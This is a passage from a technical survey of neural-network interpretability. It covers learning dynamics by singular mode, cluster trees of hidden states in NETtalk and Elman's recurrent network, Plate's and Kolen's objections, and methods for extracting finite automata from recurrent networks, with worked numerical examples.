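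Under these conditions, learning depends on the input-output correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each input goes with each output. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of modes. Each mode links a contrast among the inputs to a contrast among the outputs, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of the link. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates the animals from the plants and links that contrast to properties such as being able to move. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

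Each mode is learned independently. Let w₁ be the strength with which the network carries a mode from the input to the hidden layer, and w₂ the strength from there to the output. The strength of the whole path is g = w₁w₂, and training moves g towards s. Back-propagation multiplies the correction to each weight by the other weight, so, in suitable units of time, w₁ grows at the rate w₂(s − g) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − g). If the two start equal they stay equal, and g then grows at the rate

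2g(s − g).

While g is tiny, this is close to 2sg, which is exponential growth at a rate set by s. Growth slows as g approaches s, so the full curve is S-shaped. Starting from g₀, the strength at time t is

g(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/g₀).

The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s. Doubling the singular value therefore cuts the learning time roughly in half.

A network without a hidden layer has only one weight to adjust for each mode, and the mode's strength g grows at the rate s − g. At any given time, all modes that started from zero have reached the same fraction of their final strength, whatever their size. In this theory, the order from broad to fine comes from the hidden layer.

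An invented example with four equally common letters shows how this could work for spelling. Suppose each letter stands for two sounds, each half the time: a for its sound in "bat" or schwa, e for its sound in "bet" or schwa, t for /t/ or "sh", and s for /s/ or "sh". Each letter has its own input unit and each of the six sounds has its own output unit, so neither code makes a more like e than like t. But a and e share a sound, as do t and s, and this gives the contrast between {a, e} and {t, s} a singular value of 0.866. The contrast between a and e has a singular value of only 0.5, as does the contrast between t and s.

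If every mode starts at 0.001, the formula gives these strengths. The last two columns use the result of Saxe and colleagues that a mode of strength g contributes to the hidden layer in proportion to √g:

| Time | {a, e} against {t, s} | a against e | Hidden distance, a to e | Hidden distance, a to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
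| End | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

At the start, all four letters are equally far apart, so a tree would have no meaningful groups. By time 5, the network has learned 87% of the broad contrast but only 23% of the finer ones, and a tree would show two clear pairs. The strongest output is then schwa for both a and e, and "sh" for both t and s, which is a small version of babbling. Later, the finer contrasts catch up and the two pairs become much less distinct, although the top of the tree keeps rising.

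Applying this theory to NETtalk is an inference, but the spelling table gives it some basis. All five vowel letters often stand for schwa, which would produce a strong mode that groups them together. Spaces and full stops are frequent and have consistent outputs, so the network would also learn them quickly, as happened at Purdue. But NETtalk has logistic units, its starting weights were as large as 0.3, and neighbouring letters in English are substantially correlated, so the formula can't predict when its vowels should separate.

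The theory could also explain why NETtalk networks with different weights had similar trees. In the linear network, the training data fix the distances between hidden patterns, while the random starting weights determine how the whole set of patterns is rotated in activation space. Rotation changes the activity of every unit but not a tree based on Euclidean distance. This would explain why Sejnowski and Rosenberg could match clusters between networks but not single units. The explanation is only approximate for NETtalk, because its units are limited to values between 0 and 1, which rules out some rotations.

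The network without hidden units could have shown whether the hidden layer is responsible for the order of learning. If it is, that network should have babbled less, or not at all. Sejnowski and Rosenberg published the network's accuracy during training but did not describe the errors it made.

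## Word classes in Elman's recurrent network

NETtalk received a letter and its neighbours all at once, through a window of fixed length. Such a window suits sentences badly because a phrase shifted by one position activates a different set of input units. Jeffrey Elman wanted a network that took in one item at a time and kept some memory of the earlier ones. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he described a simple way to build one and trained it to predict the next word in short sentences. His cluster analysis of its hidden-unit activations produced a tree that separated nouns from verbs.

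### A network with a memory

Elman's design, the simple recurrent network, adds a set of context units to the usual layers, one for each hidden unit. After every step, the program copies the activity of the hidden units into the context units. At the next step, the context units feed into the hidden layer along with the new input, through weights that training adjusts like any others. If x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the activation vector of the hidden layer, then, leaving out the thresholds,

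h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t − 1)),

where W holds the weights from the input units, U holds the weights from the context units, and f is the logistic function. The activation vector, or hidden state, therefore depends on the current word and on the previous hidden state, which depended on the word before that, and so on back to the start of the text.

Back-propagation treats the context units as ordinary inputs, so its corrections reach back only one step. As Chater and Conkey (1992) explained in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, training therefore reliably teaches the network to carry information forward only if it also helps with the predictions made before it is needed. Otherwise the information survives only by chance. They tested this by training networks to repeat a random string of bits after a delay, a task in which no bit helps to predict another. The networks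 managed only short delays, and needed a relatively large number of hidden units to do it.

### Twenty-nine words in short sentences

Elman's vocabulary had 29 words, 18 nouns and 11 verbs. A program produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates, such as a person, an eating verb and a food ("girl eat bread") or an animal and a verb of movement ("cat move"). Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,500 words, with no markers between sentences.

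Each word had its own input unit, and the network was trained to predict the next word, which was coded the same way. Like the output code in Rosenberg's version of NETtalk, this code made every pair of items equally different, so it gave the network no information about word classes. The network had 150 hidden units and was trained on six passes through the whole stream.

No network could predict this text perfectly. After "girl eat", the next word is one of three foods, so the best possible output assigns about a third to each. When Elman scored the outputs against the words that actually came next, the error was 0.88, only slightly better than the 1.0 a network would get by switching off every output unit. He therefore also compared the outputs with the true probabilities, which he estimated by finding all the sentences with the same beginning and counting how they continued. The root-mean-square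 error was then 0.053, and the average cosine between the outputs and the probabilities was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

### The tree of 29 words

After training, Elman averaged the hidden states for each word and clustered the 29 mean vectors.

The two main branches separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take a direct object, those that never do, and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into people and animals, and the animals into small ("cat", "mouse", "dog") and large ("lion", "dragon", "monster"). The inanimate nouns divided into foods, breakable things, and a group containing "book", "rock" and "car", which could be the subject of a verb such as "move".

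The network had no information about what any of these words refer to. Elman credits Jay McClelland with comparing its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Lions were grouped with dragons because the templates allowed both to eat people and smash plates, which cats and mice could not do. Elman had written these classes into the templates, so the order of the words reflected them, just as NETtalk's dictionary contained regularities of spelling. But the network received only one word after another, without the templates or the class names.

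Elman then generated another 10,000 sentences with the invented word "zog" in place of "man" and ran them through the network once, without further training. In the new tree, "zog" had the same position among the other words as "man" had in the old one. Elman suggested that people may use word order in a similar way to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

The result also indicates that the preceding words can be enough to determine a word's position in the tree. The 29 training words used 29 of the network's 31 input units, so "zog" presumably used one of the two spare units. Back-propagation does not change the weights from a unit that is always off, so that unit's weights would still have had their random starting values. In that case, the input for "zog" added the same arbitrary pattern to the hidden layer every time, and only the context units could have placed it among the words for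 people.

### Plate's objection

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging the hidden states before clustering is "dangerous". A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Averaging over all of a word's contexts will therefore give words of the same class similar mean vectors. Plate pointed out that this could happen even in a network that had learned nothing.

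A small invented example shows how. Suppose a text alternates between the nouns "man" and "woman" and the verbs "see" and "chase", with every combination equally common. An untrained network has eight hidden units. Four respond to the current word, one for each word, and the other four respond in the same way to the previous word. (Random weights would mix the two effects across all the units, but separating them simplifies the arithmetic.) The unit for the current word has an activity of 0.3, and the unit for the previous word has an activity of 0.6.

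"Man" follows "see" and "chase" equally often. Its mean vector therefore has 0.3 on the unit for "man" as the current word, and 0.3 on each of the units for "see" and "chase" as the previous word. The mean vector for "woman" differs only on the two units for the current noun, so the distance between them is 0.424. The verbs follow nouns, so the mean vector for "see" shares no active units with the one for "man", and the distance between them is 0.735. A tree of the four means would separate the nouns from the verbs without any training.

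In the same footnote, Elman describes Plate's proposed check, which clusters the individual occurrences of each word instead of the averages. Each occurrence should be closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of any other word. The untrained network fails this test because "man" after "see" is at a distance of 0.849 from "man" after "chase", but only 0.424 from "woman" after "see".

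Elman did the check on all of the roughly 27,500 hidden states, which required computing about 377 million distances. The tree was too large to print, but he reported that every occurrence fell on the branch for its own word, and that the tree above those branches was the same as before. He printed part of the tree for "boy" and "girl". For both nouns, with some exceptions, occurrences at the start of a sentence were grouped together, as were those at the end, and the final ones were grouped further by the words before them. The hidden states thus encoded both the word and information about its position in the sentence, and averaging them into mean vectors had obscured the position information.

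These results show that Elman's averages were reasonable summaries of the single occurrences. They don't fully answer Plate, because an untrained network can also pass the check. In the invented case, this happens if the two activities are swapped, so that the current word has the stronger effect:

| Distance | Previous word stronger | Current word stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of "man" to mean of "woman" | 0.424 | 0.849 |
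| Mean of "man" to mean of "see" | 0.735 | 0.900 |
| "Man" after "see" to "man" after "chase" | 0.849 | 0.424 |
| "Man" after "see" to "woman" after "see" | 0.424 | 0.849 |

In the right-hand column, every occurrence is closest to another occurrence of the same word, and the means still divide into nouns and verbs, but by a smaller margin. Average linkage separates nouns from verbs even in a tree of single occurrences, joining the two nouns at 0.899 and the nouns to the verbs at 0.949.

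Elman did not publish a tree for the same network before training, which would be needed to tell whether training produced the word classes. Later work suggests that such a tree would have had some structure. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) found that the hidden states of recurrent networks with random weights already cluster by the most recent inputs. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková explain that when the starting weights are small, each step shrinks the effect of everything before it, so two texts that end in the same few words leave the network in nearly the same state.

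A random recurrent layer can even be good enough for predicting words. Frank and Jacobsson (2010) cite research in which networks that kept their random recurrent weights predicted words at least as well as simple recurrent networks, although in other studies the networks with random weights generalised relatively poorly.

*Organization of the state space of a simple recurrent network* (Čerňanský, Beňušková and Makula, 2007) provides the best evidence that training matters. It compares the hidden states before and after training on sequences with recursive grammatical structure. The clusters reflected the most recent individual words before training, and the categories and subcategories of those words afterwards. This supports Elman's view that the network learns word classes. His published tree is weaker evidence, because averaging can turn states organised by individual words into a tree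 of word classes, as in the invented case.

### The same tree from word counts

Chater and Conkey repeated Elman's experiment with the same grammar and the same number of hidden units. Their network predicted less accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.2 compared with Elman's 0.05. They thought this might be because they had given each word its own input unit, but Elman's network, as published, also had one unit per word, so the cause is unclear.

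Their tree was also less tidy than Elman's. When they averaged the hidden states by the current word, as he had, nouns and verbs separated poorly and some smaller classes were mixed up. Averaging the same states by the word the network was supposed to predict next separated the nouns from the verbs. The kinds of noun were then very distinct, and the kinds of verb somewhat less so. Averaging the change that each word caused in the hidden state worked about as well.

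Chater and Conkey then built a tree without using a network. For each word, they calculated from the training text how likely every other word was to come next, and clustered the words by these probabilities. This tree was very similar to the one they had got by averaging hidden states by the current word. They reported similar matches for their other two analyses. One of these had averaged hidden states by the predicted word, and its counterpart clustered words by the probabilities of the words that came before them.

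Elman's templates may explain why the choice of average mattered so much. Foods such as "bread" occur only at the end of a sentence, and so do verbs that never take an object, such as "sleep". Both are followed by a new sentence, so they have the same next-word probabilities, and a network could give them the same hidden state without making its predictions any worse. The preceding words differ, because "bread" comes after "eat" and "sleep" comes after a word for a person, and averaging by the predicted word uses this difference.

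"Bread" and "sleep" were on opposite sides of the highest fork in Elman's tree, so the tree reflected more than next-word probabilities. The network's hidden states must also have contained information about the current word or the words before it that was not needed to predict the next one.

One reading of the match between the trees, close to Thornton's, is that the network adds nothing, because anyone could have found the word classes by counting. Chater and Conkey instead took the match as a sign that the network was picking up the relevant statistics. They expected a more powerful training method to produce much the same clusters, because they thought the data were the limiting factor.

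The second reading is better because, as with NETtalk, the network could have failed to learn these statistics. Elman's comparison of the outputs with the true probabilities is better evidence that it succeeded than the cluster tree is, because the comparison tests this directly and gives a number, while Chater and Conkey judged the similarity of their trees by eye. The tree is more useful for finding out how the hidden layer arranges what it has learned, including distinctions that make no difference to the output. But the three analyses show that the same hidden states can produce a good or a poor tree of word classes depending on how the analyst averages them, so a poor tree does not prove that the network failed to learn the classes.

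The first reading has a practical use. If word counts predict which classes a network will form, researchers can study the counts in real language before training a network, to see what information about word classes is available. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, did this with a large collection of speech addressed to children and found that the contexts in which words occur are a powerful cue to their classes. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child’s Linguistic Experience*, trained neural networks on the language that a single child had heard. The networks formed clusters of nouns, transitive verbs and intransitive verbs, and also of categories such as animals and clothing. Elman's result therefore does not depend on using a program to generate sentences from templates.

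### Paths through activation space

A cluster tree of hidden states leaves out the order in which the network passed through them. A tree of mean vectors also averages together the states from every position in which a word occurs. The noun "window" therefore has only one mean vector, although it is the subject in "the window broke" and the object in "the boy broke the window". Elman raised the problem of order at the end of the 1990 paper and took up both problems in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991).

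The new sentences had relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. Some verbs required an object, some allowed one, and some could not take one. The network had 70 hidden units and again predicted the next word. A full stop now marked the end of each sentence. The network failed to learn when Elman gave it the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and then raised the share with relative clauses to 25%, 50% and finally 75%. After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network correctly predicted a plural verb to go with "boys", despite the singular noun and verb in between.

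Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states to see how the network kept track of this. He ran chosen sentences through the network, plotted the state after each word along one or two of the components, and joined the points in order. He called these paths trajectories.

The second component reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The paths for the two sentences separated at the first word, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer needed to predict the next word. In a simple sentence such as "boy hears boys", the difference disappeared at the verb. Averaging the vectors for "chase" would largely cancel this difference, because the average would combine cases with singular and plural main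 subjects. Clustering single occurrences might reveal it, but the tree would not show how long it lasted within a sentence.

This ability fits Chater and Conkey's account of the network's memory. In a sentence such as "dog who chases cat sees girl", the verb in the relative clause, "chases", must also agree in number with "dog". Remembering that number therefore helps the network predict a word before it reaches the main verb, unlike remembering a bit in the random string, which has no such earlier use.

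Other components encoded other grammatical distinctions. In a plot of the first and third, subject nouns and object nouns occupied different regions, and "walks", "sees" and "chases" had different positions depending on whether they took an object. The fourth separated nouns from verbs, which was also the top split in the 1990 tree. Elman compared words to the numbers in a lock's combination, in which each number moves the lock into a new state and its effect depends on the numbers before it.

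Elman found these components by looking through plots of the hidden states, so he may have chosen ones that just happened to look meaningful. He used familiar grammatical distinctions and closely matched sentences, which makes this less likely, but he did not report how well the second component separated singular from plural subjects across the whole test set. He also did not move a hidden state along that component to see whether the predicted verb changed. The plots show when information about the subject's number was present, but they are only indirect evidence that the network used this component to choose the verb.

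For relative clauses, Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh. The path through "boy chases boy" had a characteristic shape, and a relative clause repeated that shape in a slightly different place, close to the noun it described. A second relative clause inside the first shifted the shape again. The network could therefore use one pattern for every clause and represent the depth of embedding by the pattern's position. The positions became less reliable after about three levels. This caused more trouble when clauses interrupted one another, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", than when each came at the end of the one before, because interrupted sentences require the network to retain several subjects at once.

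Elman found that the network's hidden states differed between the two relative clauses in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", although it could have predicted equally well by returning to the same states. Networks trained on strings from finite-state grammars also retained information about how they had reached a state. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart, and fall on different branches of a cluster tree, because of differences in their history that don't affect the network's predictions.

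## Clusters of hidden states as the states of a machine

With a finite-state grammar, researchers know exactly what a recurrent network has to remember, so they can compare its clusters with a known answer. Such a grammar consists of nodes joined by arrows, each with a letter on it. To generate a string, one walks from the start node to the end and writes down the letter on each arrow along the way. What can come next depends only on the current node, not on the route taken to it. The psychologist Arthur Reber used this grammar in experiments on how people learn rules from examples:

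| Node | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| Start | T (to node 1), P (to node 2) |
| 1 | S (back to node 1), X (to node 3) |
| 2 | T (back to node 2), V (to node 4) |
| 3 | X (to node 2), S (to node 5) |
| 4 | P (to node 3), V (to node 5) |
| 5 | none (end of string) |

TXS and TSXXTVPS follow the grammar, but TXT does not, because TX leads to node 3, where only X or S can follow. Each letter occurs on two arrows that lead to different nodes, so a network can't predict the next letter from the current one alone.

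### Clusters that match the grammar

In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings generated at random from Reber's grammar. They then counted a string as accepted if, at every step, the network gave the letter that came next an activity above 0.3. In one test, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings. In another, with 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest.

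The researchers clustered the hidden states for single letters in a small set of strings without first averaging the states, so Plate's objection to mean vectors does not apply. The states formed one group for each node, whatever the current letter was. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and XS all finish at node 5, and their final states were on the same branch.

For the string TXXVV, the activities of the network's three hidden units were (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) after the T, (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) after the first X and (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) after the second. The states after the two X's are 0.69 apart, and the network predicted S or X after the first but T or V after the second. The states after the T and the first X are almost as far apart, at 0.66, although the network predicted S or X after both. These two states have to differ because another X leads to node 3 from node 1, where the T ends,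 but to node 2 from node 3, where the first X ends. Some networks with three hidden units had almost the same hidden state for nodes 1 and 3 and could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

Such a close match between clusters and nodes was "rather the exception than the rule". In a network with 15 hidden units, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The hidden states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 were split according to which arrow had led to the node, although the arrow makes no difference to what can follow. Someone who knew only the cluster tree would therefore have counted more states than the grammar has, even though larger networks could still recognise the grammar perfectly.

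A network can use this extra information about the path when the task requires it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 grammatical strings with at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the network gave P an activity of 0.54 and V 0.48, because the full string could be either TSSXXVPS or TSSXXVV. After TSSSXXV, P fell to 0.02 and V rose to 0.97, because TSSSXXVPS would have nine letters. The network also did well on the other 22 strings. Out of 165 predictions, it wrongly predicted a letter in 10 cases and failed to predict a possible one in 10 others.

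### Turning clusters into a machine

Unlike a dendrogram, a machine built from the clusters makes predictions about new strings, so it can be tested on them. The machine is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states. Each symbol it reads moves it from its current state to exactly one next state, and it accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from networks that had learned to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in detail:

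1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. With N hidden units, this divides activation space into q^N cells.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol, and record which cell the new hidden state falls in. Every new cell becomes a state of the machine, and the first hidden state to reach it represents the whole cell from then on.
3. Repeat this from every new cell until no more appear. States in which the output unit is above 0.5 are accepting.
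4. Minimise the machine by merging any states that accept exactly the same continuations.

Dividing the space into cells is a crude form of clustering, and Omlin and Giles note that hierarchical clustering could replace it. Minimising the machine removes redundant states, such as those that arise when a network has several clusters for one node.

Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated grammar that they did not look at beforehand. They trained four networks on its first 1,000 strings, and three learned them all. Two of the three yielded the same 10-state machine for at least one value of q. Most other values gave machines with over 100 states, so the researchers chose the 10-state machine because it was small and recurred, and it matched the grammar exactly. The networks themselves usually made errors on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols.

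Omlin and Giles repeated this on a larger scale, again with a random 10-state machine. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets and extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. They discarded any machine that got a training string wrong, then compared the smallest remaining one from each network with the others. These are the average error rates for three of the training sets:

| Training strings | Test strings | Networks | Smallest machine | Other machines |
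|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | up to 15 symbols | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 symbols | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | up to 15 symbols | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |

With enough training data, the machines made far fewer mistakes than the networks. Omlin and Giles explain that a network's hidden states drift as a string gets longer, while a machine's states cannot.

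This result is better for learning grammars than for understanding networks. With 1,000 training strings, the smallest machines and the networks must have disagreed on at least 4.5% of the longest test strings. An extracted machine can therefore misdescribe either the grammar or the network, and correcting the network's mistakes makes it a worse description of the network.

### An extraction by hand

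A network with one hidden unit is enough to show both kinds of error. Suppose its task is to reject any string that contains two 0s in a row and accept all others. Its hidden activity h starts at 1, and it accepts a string if h is above 0.5 at the end. With f as the logistic function, its invented weights give these updates:

- after a 0, the new activity is f(12h − 11);
- after a 1, the new activity is f(12h − 5).

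The first partition splits the range into two cells at 0.5. From the starting activity, a 0 gives 0.731 and a 1 gives 0.999. Both are in the same cell as the starting activity, so the extraction stops with one state that accepts every string. But a second 0 takes the activity from 0.731 to 0.097, and the network rejects the string 00, so testing the machine on that string is enough to show the error.

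Now use four cells, with borders at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A 0 takes the starting activity from the top cell to 0.731, in the third. From there, a 1 gives 0.978, which is back in the top cell, and a 0 gives 0.097, in the bottom cell. Both symbols keep the activity in the bottom cell, so the machine is complete:

| State | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cell | third | top | yes |
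| Third cell | bottom | top | yes |
| Bottom cell | bottom | bottom | no |

This machine follows the intended rule perfectly. Using 20 cells would add a second rejecting state, because 0.097 would then fall in a different cell from the activities that follow it. Neither rejecting state leads back to an accepting one, so minimising the machine would merge them and give the same three states.

However, the network does not follow the rule perfectly. As it reads 010101010, its activity after each 0 falls from 0.731 to 0.675, 0.618, 0.505 and finally 0.109, so it rejects a string it should accept. With 100 cells, the extraction picks up this drift and, after minimising, gives a nine-state machine that makes the same mistake. But this machine still differs from the network on other strings:

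| | 00 | 010101010 | 10101010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | reject | accept | accept |
| Network | reject | reject | reject |
| Machine from 2 cells | accept | accept | accept |
| Machine from 4 cells | reject | accept | accept |
| Machine from 100 cells | reject | reject | accept |

The machine built from 100 cells fails on 10101010 because it treats an activity of 0.999 as identical to the starting value of 1. In the network, that difference grows until the final activity is 0.499, just below the threshold.

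### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this kind of problem can affect any attempt to describe a continuous system with a finite list of states. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden states that are close together need not meet this condition. In Kolen's example, a network with three hidden units runs by itself from a thousand starting points, all inside a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps the points no longer all give the same output, and after 50 they have spread across the whole region in which the network operates. Dividing the space of hidden states into smaller cells would delay this spread but not prevent it.

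Kolen also argued that the observer's choice of cells can determine how complex a system appears. For example, an observer might check a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing r when it is on the right and l when it is on the left. One turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. No finite automaton can recognise the language produced by wheels of all speeds, because the automaton would have to count without limit, but a context-free grammar can describe it. If the observer adds a third region, c, there are three runs to match, so the same wheels produce a more complex language that no context-free grammar can describe.

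This example is less of a problem for networks, because a wheel has no output, while a network that accepts and rejects strings already divides its activation space in two. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, started from that division. They split a region only when the same symbol sent different parts of it into different regions, and repeated this until no more splits were necessary. If the process stops, the resulting machine matches the network exactly. In practice, they had to approximate activation space with grids of points, one 200 × 200 and the other 500 × 500. A machine that kept growing on the finer grid was a sign that no finite automaton matched the network.

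Blair and Pollack trained seven networks, each with two hidden units, on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple rules for binary strings. Four of the networks eventually matched a finite machine, but the other three did not, even after 10,000 passes through the training data. For one of these three, the machine grew from 341 states on the coarse grid to 881 on the fine one, although the rule the network was meant to learn needs only three. The training sets were small, and these three networks had fitted them with something more complicated than the intended rule.

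Another network changed from one kind to the other in a single training step, which moved its weights by only 0.004 but shrank the extracted machine from 2,564 states to four. A cluster tree would probably look much the same before and after such a small change. Cluster trees can also fail to show a machine. In one of the four networks that matched a finite machine, the hidden states formed no obvious clusters, yet the analysis found seven states.

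*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) gave extraction a theoretical basis. According to the textbook chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, Casey showed that a network that reliably behaves like a finite automaton must have a separate region of activation space for each state. Each symbol must move every point in a region to the correct next region. The four cells in the worked example fail this test, because a 0 should take every point in the top cell to the third cell, but it takes 0.90 to 0.45. Blair and Pollack add that Casey showed the cell method will find the automaton if the network behaves reliably and the cells are small enough.

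A single machine extracted using one choice of cells is therefore weak evidence, though Kolen's objection does not rule out extraction. Kolen accepted that the objection does not matter to an engineer who only wants an automaton and will discard the network afterwards.

### Clusters before training

Kolen found, in a test on Reber's grammar, that the hidden states of untrained recurrent networks already cluster by recent inputs. Kolen ran a network with two hidden units and random weights on all the grammatical strings of up to eight letters, and its hidden states grouped by the last two letters. In this grammar, the last two letters always determine the node, so small clusters matched the nodes without any training.

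This is a serious problem for the claim that a network discovers the nodes, but the two trees differ. In Kolen's tree, the larger branches follow the last letter. Strings ending in XS, which finish at node 5, are grouped with strings ending in TS and SS, which finish at node 1. Strings ending in VV also finish at node 5 but are on another branch. In the trained network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, all the strings at node 5 were grouped together. Some clustering exists before training, but training had brought together states that called for the same prediction.

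Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had followed this process in an earlier paper, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, using a smaller grammar with 12 training strings. Before training, the hidden states were already grouped by letter and, within each letter, by the letters before it. After 100 passes, the states for letters with similar predictions had moved closer together, and the differences due to earlier letters had almost disappeared. By 700 passes, the network clearly distinguished the first and second occurrences of a letter.

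Tiňo and colleagues, who traced such clusters to small starting weights, also calculated how far apart the states in a cluster can be. If each symbol multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most C, with C less than 1, then two strings that end in the same L symbols lead to states at most C^L × √N apart in a network with N hidden units. With 16 hidden units and C = 0.5, two states can start up to 4 apart but are at most 0.125 apart after five shared symbols.

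They also measured how well these clusters predict the next symbol. They grouped a network's hidden states with k-means and counted which symbols followed each cluster. The scores below are the average surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is guessing evenly among the four symbols. One dataset consisted of changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser. The other was an artificial language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, so that 122 must be followed by 443.

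| | Laser | Mirror language |
|---|---|---|
| Best model using only recent symbols | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, an untrained network's clusters did almost as well as a trained network. On the mirror language, where the best possible score was about 0.48, training made a large difference, because recent symbols alone do not show how the first half began. Tiňo and colleagues concluded that researchers should always compare a trained recurrent network with models of recent symbols and with clusters from the same network before training. Reber's grammar is also a poor test of memory, because remembering two letters is enough.

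### When the state is a probability

Anyone who knows Reber's grammar can work out the current node from the letters so far. For many other sources, the symbols leave the state uncertain, and a predictor can at best track the probability of each state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Suppose someone tosses either a fair coin or a biased one that comes up heads 90% of the time, and has a 10% chance of switching coins after each toss. If both coins are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next toss will use the biased coin. It is 0.61 after one head, 0.69 after two heads and 0.23 after one tail. The number of different values keeps growing as the sequences get longer, and each value calls for a slightly different prediction. A recurrent network that predicted the tosses as well as possible would need a different hidden state for each value.

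Clustering those hidden states would divide a continuous quantity into arbitrary groups, much as Kolen feared. The beliefs about two coins lie along a line, and beliefs about three coins would fill part of a triangle, with one corner for each coin. A more suitable test is to calculate the beliefs for many sequences, fit a linear function that predicts them from the hidden states, and check its predictions on new sequences. This test can fail, as an extracted machine can. It also works for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because it needs only their activations and the calculated beliefs. Trained networks must again be compared with untrained ones, since recent tosses alone largely determine the belief.

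### From cells to queries

Later extraction methods rely less on the geometry of activation space. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to queries about whether particular strings belong to a language. Once it has a candidate automaton, it requests a string that the candidate classifies incorrectly and uses any such string to improve the candidate.

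Running a trained network on a string shows whether the network accepts it. Finding a string on which the candidate machine and the network disagree is harder. Weiss and colleagues found such strings by comparing the candidate with a rough division of activation space, which they refined as needed. Their method worked efficiently even on networks with large hidden layers, for which a fixed grid would have far too many cells. In the worked example, L* could start with the machine that accepts everything and correct it after receiving 00 as a counterexample. It would detect the network's drift only if the search found a string such as 010101010.

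In a talk, Weiss (2021) traces how researchers extended extraction beyond finite automata. Some methods recover weighted automata, which assign each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Others recover context-free grammars, which can describe the mirror language.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) returned to an approach closer to hierarchical clustering. State merging generally starts with a separate state for every prefix of the strings in the data, then combines states that appear equivalent. Unlike a dendrogram, the result has to remain a working machine, so if two merged states lead to different states on the same symbol, those states must be merged too. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven Tomita languages, and found that using more data for extraction helped. Blair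 and Pollack's networks had matched a finite machine for only four of the seven, but they had two hidden units and very little training data, so their failures may be due more to those conditions than to a general limit of recurrent networks.

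## What cluster trees missed, and why they lost favour

The clusters of a network that reads aloud can be checked against its own pronunciation, since there is no finite-state grammar to compare them with. If a tree groups words by what the network does with them, words with the same vowel sound should share a branch. Bullinaria tested this on a later relative of NETtalk in a 1997 chapter that expanded a conference paper, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994). The tree built from average activations looked sensible, but the tree of individual words put exceptions such as "give" and "pint" with the wrong sounds, even though the network pronounced both correctly.

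### Exceptions on the wrong branch

The network had a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and two sets of 38 output units. Each set had one unit per phoneme, and the network needed two sets because a letter such as the x in "box" can stand for two phonemes. NETtalk's training data paired letters with phonemes in advance. Bullinaria's program instead tried every possible pairing for a word and trained the network on the one that gave the smallest error. The network learned all the one-syllable words in its training set, including the irregular ones, and got 98.8% right on a set of 166 invented words. It had about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, because Bullinaria also wanted to model brain damage and needed a network that could lose a few units without failing.

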